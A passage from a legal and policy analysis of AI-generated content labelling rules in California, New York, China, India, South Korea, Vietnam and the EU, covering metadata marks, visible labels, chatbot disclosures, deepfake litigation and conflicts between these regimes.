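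Becker mainly argued that visible labels lead people to treat unlabeled content as authentic and labeled content as suspect, whether or not either conclusion is justified. Others told the Senate that labels are easy to fake. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, wrote that offenders reportedly label real images of child abuse as AI-generated so that investigators will look elsewhere first. The deletion does little to prevent this, because an offender can type "AI-generated" across an image without any help from the generator's maker.

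The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a campaign group, objected to the deletion, calling visible disclosures the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from. It was right that hardly anyone will upload a video to a checking tool. But the old duty also did little for viewers, because a user who wanted to deceive people could leave the visible disclosure switched off.

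Like California, Utah now has a provenance statute, and Washington's legislature has adopted HB 1170. According to the same group, HB 1170 copied the California Act, including the visible option. A provider that follows California's amended text may therefore still have to offer that option to users in Washington.

### Licensees, platforms and cameras

Many companies build products on somebody else's generator. An advertising network might license the Californian video system, rebrand it and switch off the marking so that clients' films look like ordinary footage. According to Morgan Lewis, the August rules obliged the provider to require licensees by contract to keep the marking function, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee had disabled it.

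SB 1000 replaced this with a longer procedure. The provider must tell each licensee about the Act when it grants the licence. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours either to end the licence or to send the licensee a notice. If it ends the licence at once, it does not have to inform anyone. If it sends a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and must report which it did. If the licensee does neither or sends no report, the provider must inform the Attorney General.

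The statute also states that providers need not monitor their licensees. This is fair to a small developer whose model thousands of strangers have downloaded, but a provider that does no monitoring will seldom gain the knowledge that starts the 72-hour period.

From January 2027, disclosure duties will apply to large social media, file-sharing services, stand-alone search engines and messaging services that can reach more than 100 people at a time. These platforms must show users the provenance data they find and, where technically feasible, may not knowingly strip it. The duties do not cover television channels. From the same day, websites that let Californians download generative models may not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required disclosures.

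From 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in the state will have to be able to record in the file which device captured the content and when. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the scheme as a three-step plan: label AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and display both labels online. The second step matters because viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing mark while most genuine photographs have none. A missing mark will remain weak evidence for years after 2028 because old phones will stay in use.

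### Synthetic people in advertisements

New York and California require a notice when an advertisement uses an artificial person, regardless of which generator made it or whether the file carries a mark. New York's law has applied since June 2026, and California's SB 1050 will apply from January 2027. SB 1050 defines a synthetic performer as a digital representation of a human, made at least partly with generative AI, that is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural person" (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). It requires the notice only if the advertisement "prominently" includes the performer.

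The supplement film easily qualifies. According to the law firm Greenspoon Marder, the prominence test covers a performer who narrates, on or off camera, or who delivers the commercial message, as the woman with the capsules does. The firm gives "this performance features a synthetic performer" and "no human performer is depicted" as acceptable wording. New York's duty applies to advertisers with actual knowledge that they are using such a performer, so an agency would have a defence there if a stock library had sold it the clip as ordinary footage.

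New York's law excludes audio advertisements, while California's includes them, so a radio version of the supplement advertisement with a generated voice will need a notice in Los Angeles but not in Buffalo. New York also exempts advertisements for films, television programmes and games where the synthetic performer appears in the work itself, and the use of AI only to translate a human performer's words. The Governor of California notes that nobody may keep using an advertisement once it has been found in violation of that state's law.

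Neither statute applies if viewers would recognise the person. If the agency had cloned a well-known actress instead of inventing someone, the issue would have been whether she had given permission, which a label does not settle. SB 1111, also signed in 2026, extends California's right of publicity to digital replicas and brings some uses of them under the state's impersonation laws, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. CalMatters' *SB 1146* (2026) describes a bill that would have required a specific disclosure when an AI-generated doctor or nurse sells health products. A committee held the bill back on 13 August, so in California an invented doctor needs the same notice as an invented customer.

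### Conversations with chatbots

Chatbot laws differ mostly in what sets off the notice.

| Law | When the notice is due |
|---|---|
| California's bot law (2018) | When someone uses a bot to mislead people about its identity in order to sell something or influence a vote |
| Utah's AI disclosure law (2024, amended 2025) | When a consumer clearly asks; without being asked, in high-risk exchanges with licensed professions |
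| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | When a reasonable consumer could take the chatbot for a human |
| New York's companion law (2025) | At the start of a conversation, at most once a day, and every three hours after that |
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots (2025) | When a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, also a reminder every three hours |

Suppose the supplement brand runs a sales assistant called Claire on its website. In Maine, the brand must disclose that Claire is a machine if customers could mistake it for an employee. In Utah, the brand has to disclose this only if a customer asks. California's bot law applies only if the brand intends to deceive customers and its site has at least ten million monthly US visitors, so most shops fall outside it. Opening each chat with "I'm an AI assistant" satisfies all three states.

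The companion chatbot laws address a different risk. Regular users usually know they are talking to software, and the repeated notices are meant to interrupt long conversations. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) describes SB 243 as a law to protect children from the potential harms of such products. Within a year, California's legislators decided that notices were not enough and passed SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, which requires operators to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child-safety audits. Tobey and colleagues also list age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat. A child who suffers actual harm can sue under SB 1119, as can a parent on the child's behalf. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) contrasts this right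 with the year's other AI and privacy bills, which leave enforcement to public authorities.

### Election deepfakes

More than twenty states regulate deceptive AI content about candidates. Most allow it if it carries a label, but a few, including Minnesota, prohibit it close to an election even with a label.

On 17 September 2024, California's governor signed three laws on AI-altered or deceptive election content. AB 2355 requires political committees to disclose AI-altered material in their advertisements. AB 2839 prohibited anyone from distributing certain deceptive election content and allowed satire and parody only with a label. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content around elections. Weeks earlier, Elon Musk had shared a video in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". Christopher Kohls, who made the video and described it as parody,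 sued California the day the laws were signed. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble brought their own challenges.

### When a compelled label breaches the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Labels are speech, so whether a state may require one depends largely on the kind of speech being labeled.

Courts apply a lenient test to disclosure requirements in advertising, which comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. Under the test, a state may require purely factual and uncontroversial information in commercial speech if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing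 deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

Outside commerce, courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that compels particular words. Few laws pass this test, which requires the state to show a compelling interest that no less restrictive measure would serve. Courts apply an intermediate test to notices about who paid for a political advertisement. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld such notices, though it struck down limits on corporate election spending.

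A labelling rule can also fail in court because of the form the label must take. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California rule requiring unlicensed pregnancy centres to disclose their status in their advertising. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. The Court found the rule unduly burdensome even under the lenient test.

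In October 2024 Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento sided with Kohls on both kinds of argument and blocked most of AB 2839. He applied strict scrutiny because the law reached political speech well beyond defamation and fraud, and he found that California could have answered false videos with true information or relied on existing law. The law also required a label on parody at least as large as the largest text in the video, which in Kohls's case would have filled the screen. At that stage the judge left in force only the requirement for a spoken notice on audio-only recordings.

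In August 2025 the judge ruled against both statutes. He held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, barred AB 2655. He therefore did not have to decide whether a state may compel a platform to label a user's video. AB 2355, which was not part of the case, is easier to defend because it binds campaign committees and requires a disclosure similar to the sponsorship notices that the Supreme Court accepted in *Citizens United*.

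Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls also challenged this law, along with a state legislator, Mary Franson. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it without deciding whether it was constitutional. The judge found that Kohls's parodies were not realistic enough for the law to threaten him, and that Franson had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. X filed its own suit in April 2025 under Section 230 and the First Amendment. Minnesota's law bans these deepfakes even if they are labeled, which burdens speech more than AB 2839 did, so it looks vulnerable once a court reaches the merits.

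The advertising statutes are easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge. Advertisers opposed SB 1050 because it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). But the statement "no human performer is depicted" is factual and hard to call controversial. The legislature also stated in the law that the notice is necessary to prevent deceptive advertising, the interest recognised in *Zauderer*. The law's other purpose, protecting actors' jobs, would be a weaker justification on its own.

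*California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, makes the better objection. Viewers already know that people in advertisements are usually actors, and California expects a notice such as "actor portrayal" only where viewers would otherwise take a performer for a real customer. The Reason Foundation would limit the AI notice to the same cases. A court could find this persuasive for a synthetic crowd cheering at a car, which misleads nobody about anything that matters to the purchase. The argument would not help the supplement brand, whose invented woman claims to have slept better. The length of the notice may be another weak point. Spoken aloud, "this performance features a synthetic performer" takes about three seconds, which is a trivial part of a 30-second film but half of a six-second audio spot.

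Hidden marks are harder to classify under the First Amendment. They contain facts about a commercial product, and because viewers cannot see them, they do not crowd out the user's message. But the generator puts them into the user's own work, which may be political satire, and the Supreme Court protected anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). SB 1000 keeps personal information out of the checking tool's results unless the person agrees. The unique identifier does not contain the user's name, but a provider that logs which account made each file could use it to find the account if a court ordered it to.

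## What do China's labelling rules require, and which other Asian countries have similar ones?

Chinese courts cannot strike down a regulation for compelling speech, so China's labelling duties have not faced the kind of lawsuit that undid California's election laws. Regulators have been able to keep adding rules, which now bind the companies that run AI generators, app stores, platforms and the users who post the content.

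### From deep synthesis to a mandatory standard

China has required some AI labels since January 2020. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) traces the first duty to rules on online audio and video, which required "prominent" labels on inauthentic recordings made with deep learning or virtual reality. Since March 2022, platforms that recommend content by algorithm have also had to label any unlabelled synthetic content they find before letting it spread further.

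The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), which took effect on 10 January 2023, governs "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for techniques that generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Article 16 requires providers to mark everything their systems produce, while Article 17 requires a label only where the content might confuse or mislead the public. The present system rests on this distinction. The Cyberspace Administration of China's interim measures on generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), have applied since 15 August 2023 and refer providers to the deep synthesis provisions for labelling.

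Neither text specified how large a label had to be or what a mark had to contain, so one company could print a banner across a picture while another added a faint logo. A platform could not be sure it would be able to read either company's mark.

Two documents that took effect on 1 September 2025 supplied the details. The first is the Labelling Measures, in which four authorities, including the cyberspace regulator and the police ministry, set out who has to do what. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) is an English translation. The second is a national standard, GB 45438-2025, which contains the technical requirements and is published as the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). The prefix GB means that the standard is mandatory, while GB/T standards are only recommended. According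 to *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeking*, in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, mandatory standards have almost the authority of law and can matter more to compliance staff than the law itself because they are concrete.

The Labelling Measures contain no fines, and Article 13 leaves regulators to punish violations under other laws. The cyberspace regulator relied partly on the Cybersecurity Law when it acted against three ByteDance services over missing labels in April 2026, according to Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026).

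### What people see and hear

China's labelling standard requires the wording of an "explicit label" to combine "AI", or the Chinese term 人工智能, with 生成 ("generated") or 合成 ("synthesised"). A label as short as "AI生成" qualifies.

| Content | Form | Position | Size or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The wording, or a small raised "AI" | Start, end or a suitable place in the middle | No minimum, but a clear font and colour |
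| Image | The wording | Edge or corner | Characters at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side |
| Audio | The wording, spoken, or a short–long, short–short rhythm | Start, end or a suitable place in the middle | Normal speaking speed, about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute |
| Video | The wording | Edge or corner of the opening picture; repeats in the middle or at the end are optional | Characters at least 5% as high as the shortest side, for at least two seconds |

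On a vertical phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the label's characters must be at least 54 pixels high. At that size, "AI生成" takes up about a seventh of the picture's width, and the eight-character version in the standard's examples, 人工智能生成合成, takes up two fifths. The label only has to appear for two seconds, so the remaining 28 seconds of the supplement film could run without one in the picture, and anyone who skipped the opening would miss it.

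The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI". Yu Yonghe, who heads the cyberspace regulator's technology bureau, defended it in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. He argued that some recordings are too short for a spoken label and that the rhythm is briefer and more distinctive. Speaking the six characters 人工智能生成 takes two to three seconds at the prescribed speed, while the rhythm can take about one. But a listener who has never learned the signal will take it for a stray beep. Yu compares the raised "AI" on text to the trademark sign, which readers also had to learn, though the letters "AI" already mean something to someone seeing the label for the first time.

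A provider can sometimes place the label outside the content. A chatbot can display a permanent notice at the top or bottom of the window or beside each answer, and a video service can place one next to the player. But if the service lets users download, copy or export the result, the exported file must carry the explicit label. The standard treats each exchange with a screenless voice assistant as a separate recording, so every answer must contain a spoken label or the audio rhythm.

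The condition that the public might be confused excludes less than it seems to. The standard's list of typical cases includes chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping, text-to-image and text-to-video services, and even music generators, and ends with any other service that generates or significantly alters information. OCPL points out that nobody has clearly defined what counts as confusing. An image service that cannot judge millions of pictures one by one will label even those that mislead nobody, such as a picture of a dragon.

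### What software reads

The "implicit label", the Chinese term for a mark, has no such condition. Every file that a generator produces must carry one in its metadata, under a field whose name contains "AIGC" (AI-generated content). The field holds a line of text with seven entries, which include the following five. `Label` is 1 if AI generated the content, 2 if AI may have generated it, and 3 if someone suspects that it did. `ContentProducer` holds the name or code of the company that runs the generator, and `ProduceID` holds that company's unique number for the file. `ContentPropagator` and `PropagateID` give the same information for the platform that distributes the file. Until a platform has handled the file, the generator's company fills these two entries with its own details.

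The last two entries, `ReservedCode1` and `ReservedCode2`, are for security data, such as a digital signature over the metadata, but neither the producer nor the platform has to use them. This is the format's main weakness compared with C2PA, where the signature is part of the record. Without a signature, anyone with a metadata editor can write `Label` 1 into a genuine photograph, or put a rival company's name in the producer's entry, and the file will pass as correctly marked.

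Each file may contain only one such record. A new platform therefore replaces the previous platform's details, so the record shows where the file came from and who distributed it last, but not the platforms in between. Yu says this saves costs, since a full history would require extra storage and processing on every platform. Regulators encourage watermarks but do not require them. Yu concedes that the industry considers watermarks more robust, but says most small and medium-sized websites could not manage the technology. The required record is easier to add and read than a watermark, but also easier to lose.

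### How a platform sorts what people upload

Article 6 of the Labelling Measures applies to platforms that distribute content, such as social networks and video apps. For each upload, the platform has to find out which of three situations it is in:

1. **Confirmed.** The platform checks the metadata for an implicit label. If the label shows that the content is AI-generated, the platform must place a conspicuous notice near it stating that it is.
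2. **Possible.** If there is no implicit label but the uploader declares the content as AI-generated, the notice must state that it may be.
3. **Suspected.** If there is neither a label in the metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation, the notice must state that users have reason to suspect AI.

In all three cases the platform also adds its name or code, its own number for the file and the matching status to the metadata. It must offer uploaders a labelling function and remind them to use it. Xiong reports in *The Label Mandate* that the notice on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, is a small semi-transparent line in the lower left corner stating that the work contains AI-generated content.

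The supplement film would probably fall into the "possible" group. Its Californian generator serves no Chinese users and does not write an AIGC field, so the metadata check finds nothing, even if a C2PA record has survived. If the distributor declares the film as AI-generated, viewers are told only that it may be, although the brand, the agency and the distributor all know that it is. The notice would have been definite if the distributor had made a Chinese version with a Chinese generator and uploaded the original file. Exporting that version again before upload can remove the metadata and make the notice tentative.

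It is less clear whether platforms have to search for undeclared AI content. OCPL describes active detection as a duty. Yu writes that detection is not mandatory, because platforms differ in their technical abilities, and that the system relies on declarations and whatever traces platforms identify. The wording of Article 6 fits Yu's account better, since platforms must label suspected content only once they have detected something. On that reading, a platform that never searches does not break the article, but it still takes a risk, because the cyberspace regulator runs repeated campaigns against unlabelled content.

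### App stores, uploaders and copies without a label

App stores must ask every developer who submits an app whether the app offers generative AI. If so, the store must check the developer's documents on labelling. The Labelling Measures do not require the store to test whether the app labels anything. A generator that runs on an ordinary website does not pass through a store.

Anyone who publishes AI-generated content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Unlike the EU's rule for deployers, this duty has no exception for private people, so it also applies to hobbyists who post deepfakes. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The ban on forgery also covers attaching an AI label to genuine footage to discredit it, a tactic that worried California's legislators.

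Article 9 lets a provider supply content without the visible label if a user asks for it. Illustrators and advertising agencies, for example, may not want a caption across a finished picture. The provider must first make clear in the user agreement that the user is responsible for labelling. It must also keep logs for at least six months, and the Chinese text specifies that these include information about who received the content. The exception covers only the visible label, so the metadata stays in the file. The Measures do not require the user to give a reason. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina reserves label-free output for paying subscribers, according to OCPL. The log is therefore the main practical check on a subscriber who wants to deceive people.

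### Labels as a means of tracing

When the cyberspace regulator announced the Labelling Measures, it said labels should alert the public and help the authorities trace content. Yu wants the labels to show who generated a piece of content and where, as well as whether AI made it. He names disinformation and deepfake fraud as the dangers and includes national security among the interests at stake. He also mentions smaller uses, such as spotting forged evidence in court and stopping shoppers from claiming refunds with AI-made pictures of damaged goods. According to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who has advised the United Nations on AI, says the purpose is to keep false and harmful information from spreading without spoiling the user's experience.

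A research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University reported that investigators traced the source of AI-made fake news in one cross-border case within 12 hours, compared with an earlier average of 72 hours. One case is weak evidence that tracing is now faster in general, but a general improvement is plausible because investigators can read the producer's name and the file number from the metadata and ask the company which account generated the file.

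The same steps work against people who have defrauded nobody. The deep synthesis provisions require providers to verify users' real identities, so an account can be traced to a named person. Human rights groups have long objected that real-name registration deters people from criticising officials, because they know the authorities can identify them. File numbers can also lead to the person who made a picture, even if somebody else posted it. Chinese companies must assist the police, who do not need a court's permission to ask. The range of forbidden content is wide. The rules for AI companions, for instance, ban content that spreads rumours, incites subversion or promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that contradict the Communist Party's. Labelling a satirical video of a party official as AI-generated does not make it lawful, and the video's metadata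 helps the police find the author.

The danger is limited because posting accounts were already tied to real names before the labelling rules, so the authorities learn little more from the labels about people who post their own work. Anyone who knows about the metadata can also remove it by taking a screenshot, so tracing works better against ordinary users who have never heard of an AIGC field than against professional fraudsters. California's marks also carry a unique identifier. The two systems differ mainly in what the law lets the authorities do with that identifier and in how much speech is illegal.

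### What China added in 2026

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) describes China's approach as "small-incision", meaning that regulators write a narrow rule for each technology or use instead of one general AI law. They issued several such rules during 2026, and most of these require a notice in addition to those already required.

China's rules for AI companions took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers must label the content and make sure users know they are talking to AI. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display reminders, including one after every two hours of continuous use, compared with three hours in New York and California.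 Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members. The rules exclude customer service, so they would not cover Claire, the supplement brand's sales assistant. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a large company, but the regulator can also order the provider to stop the service.

Uploaders of short videos must choose a label from a compulsory list before a video can appear, and the list covers fictional elements as well as AI, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). The regulator tried the system on 12 platforms before extending it in May. There are six compulsory labels, and platforms must check older videos in batches and correct those that lack the right one, according to China Daily's *短视频内容标注 content labeling for short videos* (2026). If an uploader can choose only one label, the supplement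 film would be hard to label, because its satisfied customer is both invented and AI-generated.

Micro-dramas, serials with very short episodes that people watch on their phones, have had their own rule since 1 September. Every episode of an AI-made drama must carry a prominently placed notice, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). Labelling duties therefore overlap within China too. The maker may need the generator's opening label, the notice in each episode and the uploader's declaration, and the platform then adds its own notice. One caption can probably serve as both the opening label and the episode notice.

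A national standard on customer service that took effect the same day bars businesses from refusing to honour their chatbots' promises to customers on the grounds that AI answers do not represent the company's position. If Claire offers a refund, the brand must honour it even if a line under her answer reads "AI-generated, for reference only".

In China, as in California, a label does not settle whether anyone may copy a real person. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that bar anyone from creating or distributing a recognisable digital replica of someone's face or voice without consent, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). A provider can be liable if it learns that its system has generated infringing content and does not act in time, and a user can be liable for deliberately prompting a system to produce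 such content. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, said, "We cannot expect every consumer to become an expert at spotting deception," which is also an argument against relying on labels alone.

China may also require an additional notice for digital humans, the lifelike synthetic presenters that sell goods in Chinese live streams. Under draft rules that the regulator published for comment in April, a prominent sign with the words "digital human" would have to stay on screen for the whole session, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The ordinary video label, by contrast, may disappear after two seconds. The provider, the business that uses the digital human and the platform would all be responsible for the sign. The draft would clearly cover a live stream with a synthetic salesperson, but it is less clear about a finished advertisement such as the supplement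 film.

### India, South Korea and Vietnam

Labelling duties took effect in three other Asian countries within six weeks of each other in early 2026. Their rules differ from China's, and from one another's, in what triggers the duty, who it applies to and what platforms have to do.

| Law | Trigger | Responsible actor | Duty of platforms that host uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: amended IT Rules, from 20 February | Synthetic sound, images or video that show a person or event and look real | Services that offer generation tools; large social media platforms | Ask uploaders, check their answers, label |
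| South Korea: AI Basic Act, from 22 January | Any output of generative AI, with a stricter rule for realistic sound, images and video | Businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it | None |
| Vietnam: AI Law, from 1 March | Marks on all AI-made sound, images and video; labels where people could be misled or where content imitates real people or events | Providers mark, deployers label | None |

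India's labelling duty covers the narrowest range of content. It excludes text, routine editing and anything that nobody would mistake for reality, so the dragon that a Chinese image service labels needs no label in India. South Korea's general duty covers the dragon, but if content is not realistic, a provider may use a mark that only software can read, as long as it also tells users at least once that AI made the result. Vietnam's law resembles Article 50 of the AI Act, including the lighter label for artistic works. The supplement film, with its lifelike woman, would meet the condition for a visible notice in India and South Korea, and also in Vietnam if viewers could take her for a real customer.

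The Paris agency's duties would differ by country. Under Korean law the duty to label falls on the generator's maker, because the agency only uses the generator and does not offer an AI service. In December 2025, however, the Korean government announced plans to require those who post AI-made advertisements to label them as well. In Vietnam the agency would be the deployer and would have to label the film itself. In India it would have to declare the film to the platform, which is legally responsible for the label, although the explainer *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) describes the rules as requiring both users and platforms to label. India also has no counterpart to Article 9 of the Chinese Measures. A service that offers a generation tool there may not let users remove the label or the metadata, so it could not sell unlabelled copies to subscribers.

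Of the three, only India gives platforms a role like the one they have in China, and only if they have more than five million registered users in the country. These platforms must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content risks losing its legal immunity for what users post. The same amendment shortened the deadline for removing unlawful content of every kind from 24–36 hours to two or three hours. Chinese platforms can label a video as "possible" or "suspected" AI content when they are unsure, but Indian platforms have only one label and must decide whether it applies, so they depend more heavily on detection software.

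## Which duties contradict each other, and can one marking and one label satisfy them all?

Only one of the six suspected clashes examined below contains a hard contradiction between disclosure duties. It concerns what a company must know about its users, and it affects few companies. The maker of a video generator can build one marking system for the EU, California and China if its software writes the data in the right order. One visible label can also cover all three, but it would be long, and in some versions of a film it would be untrue.

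California's column in the table combines the AI Transparency Act, which covers generators, with SB 1050, which covers advertisements from January 2027.

| | EU | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Generating content; publishing a deepfake or certain texts | Generating or altering content; advertising with a synthetic performer | Advertising with a synthetic performer | Generating content for the public; publishing it on a platform |
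| Content types | Marks: sound, images, video, text. Labels: deepfakes, public-interest text | Marks: sound, images, video. Notices: advertisements, including audio | Advertisements, except audio | Text, sound, images, video, virtual scenes |
| Responsible actor | Provider marks, deployer labels | Provider marks, advertiser gives notice, large platforms show marks from 2027 | Advertiser who knows that the performer is synthetic | Provider marks and labels, uploader declares, platform checks and adds a notice |
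| Marking format | Open; the Code of Practice asks for signed metadata and a watermark | Open, but with a list of required facts | None | Fixed "AIGC" metadata field; watermark optional |
| Visible label | Clear, by first exposure | Only in advertisements | Conspicuous notice in the advertisement | Fixed wording, minimum size, at least two seconds in video |
| Exceptions | Standard editing, reviewed text, crime-fighting; lighter form for evident art | Minor edits, some games, assistive systems until 2029, performers who are not prominent | Advertisements for works that feature the performer; AI translation of a human performer | Visible label only where the public might be confused; unlabelled copies on request |

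Many duties that look opposed in the table apply to different people. California does not require the generator's maker to add a visible label, and New York does not require anyone to add a mark, but neither state forbids them. Such duties add to one another because they concern different notices or different parties, so meeting one does not affect the others. Two laws can conflict only where they regulate the same thing.

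### Marks and the people behind them

Under paragraph 94 of the European Commission's Guidelines, a mark records how content was made, not who made it. Providers should not process information about the content's creator for marking, and should delete any other personal data as soon as a check is finished. Despite its name, the `ContentProducer` entry that the Standardization Administration of China requires does not contradict this, because it names the company behind the generator and no entry names the user. California's mark likewise names only the provider and its system.

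The unique number in the file is harder to reconcile. Both California and China require one, and EU data protection law treats a number as personal data when the company holding it can link it to a person. If the generator's maker logs which account produced which number, it can trace the mark on the supplement film to an editor in Paris. The maker can avoid this by assigning random numbers and keeping no list that connects them to accounts. California allows that, because its Act requires a number in the file but no record of the user behind it. Since 2025, the California Business and Professions Code has also distinguished data about the system from data that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user.

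California's definition of personal provenance data is looser than EU law because it excludes information inside a digital signature. If a freelance illustrator digitally signs her work under her own name, the name is not personal provenance data in California but is still personal data in the EU. A company that follows the EU rule satisfies both, so the duties about the file's contents are divergent.

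China requires providers to verify users' real identities and to keep records of who received copies without a visible label. These rules apply to services in mainland China, so a company that serves French users from Europe and Chinese users through a separate Chinese business can follow each law in its own place. A French company that offers its generator directly to the Chinese public must follow both laws at once. The General Data Protection Regulation covers the processing by its French office wherever the users live, and it accepts a legal obligation as a reason for processing only if the obligation comes from EU law or a member state's law. The company might argue that it has a legitimate interest in obeying Chinese law. But if the Chinese police order it to reveal who made a satirical video, Article 48 of the Regulation bars it from complying unless an international agreement or another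 of the Regulation's grounds for transfer covers the request. Chinese law requires it to assist directly, and no marking or label can resolve that contradiction.

### Two metadata records in one file

One image can carry both the Chinese metadata label and a C2PA record, because they are stored in different places. Chinese platforms look for a line of text in a field whose name contains "AIGC". For images, Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025) explains that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, recommends putting this text in XMP, a block of descriptive text that many file formats can hold. A C2PA record is a signed package of nested boxes stored elsewhere in the file or in a separate file.

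The C2PA record can also hold the information California requires. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the record of a newly generated file must contain the time, the name of the tool and a standard code that signals AI. It may also contain custom fields, such as a file number. The record describes new content as "created" and altered content as "opened" and then edited, which fits the distinction SB 1000 introduced.

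The Chinese entries could also go into custom fields, but Chinese platforms would not look for them there, so the generator has to write them separately. It can use the same number in both records. According to IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements*, no globally recognised numbering system for content exists, but this does little harm here because each provider's numbers only need to be unique among its own files. The Chinese format mostly allows basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, so a random string of letters and digits works in both records.

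One clause of the Chinese standard could still produce a contradiction, although a narrower reading that avoids it is more convincing. The clause permits only one implicit label in a file's metadata, and the standard defines implicit labels broadly, as labels in the file's data that users do not readily notice. A C2PA record stating that AI made the film fits this definition, so a file with both that record and the AIGC label might contain one label too many. But the same clause requires the label to follow the AIGC format, so the limit most likely exists to prevent a second AIGC line with different details. Companies that rely on this reading have no official confirmation of it.

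The order in which software writes the records causes more trouble in practice. When the distributor uploads the film in Shanghai, the Chinese app has to write its own name and number into the metadata. If the hash in the C2PA record covers that part of the file, the check fails and an honestly marked film looks tampered with. The generator's software can write the AIGC line first and leave it out of the hash, but then anyone can change the line without breaking the signature. The app could instead sign a new C2PA record that refers to the old one. This would preserve the history, but Chinese apps would have to adopt a standard that Chinese law does not mention. The duties differ, and meeting both weakens the guarantee for one of the records.

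### Platforms that must check uploads

Large platforms in India and all platforms in China must check what users upload, but Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits imposing a general obligation on platforms to monitor what their users store or transmit.

Article 8 binds lawmakers, courts and authorities, but leaves companies free to check content voluntarily. France could not copy India's rule, but a platform that builds a detection system for India may run the same system in France. Under Article 7 of the Act, a platform doesn't lose its immunity for users' posts merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith. For a company that operates in all three places, the Indian and Chinese duties therefore add to the EU duties without contradicting them.

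A platform that uses one system worldwide must still meet its European obligations. If it shows a video to fewer people because its software suspects the video is AI-generated, the Digital Services Act requires it to give the uploader a statement of reasons. A "suspected AI" notice that doesn't affect the video's reach probably doesn't trigger this duty.

Messaging is the exception, because the EU rules on the confidentiality of communications do bind companies. California's duty to show provenance data will also extend to large group messaging services. In a group chat with 150 members, half in Sacramento and half in Lyon, a company that inspects each file on its servers to comply with California's duty also inspects the French members' communications, which EU law generally forbids without their consent. The company can avoid this conflict by having the app read the mark on the recipient's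 phone after delivery. With that design the duties are divergent, but a service that can only inspect files centrally would face a contradiction.

### Labels that an American state cannot compel

A federal judge struck down California's requirement to label parodies of candidates, while the EU and China both require some disclosure for the same video. Pillsbury's *New California AI Laws* cites free speech, platform liability and limits on states' enforcement powers as grounds on which companies have challenged such laws. All three grounds limit what a state can require, but the First Amendment does not stop a satirist from adding a label voluntarily.

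An American who earns his living from such parodies and posts them on the open internet is probably a deployer under the AI Act, since he can foresee that Europeans will watch. He owes them the lighter notice for evident satire, which he can put in the description beside the video without breaking American law. If he refuses, he may face a European fine that American courts would be unlikely to help collect. His objection to the EU telling him what to say is serious, but he can still obey, so the duties are divergent rather than contradictory.

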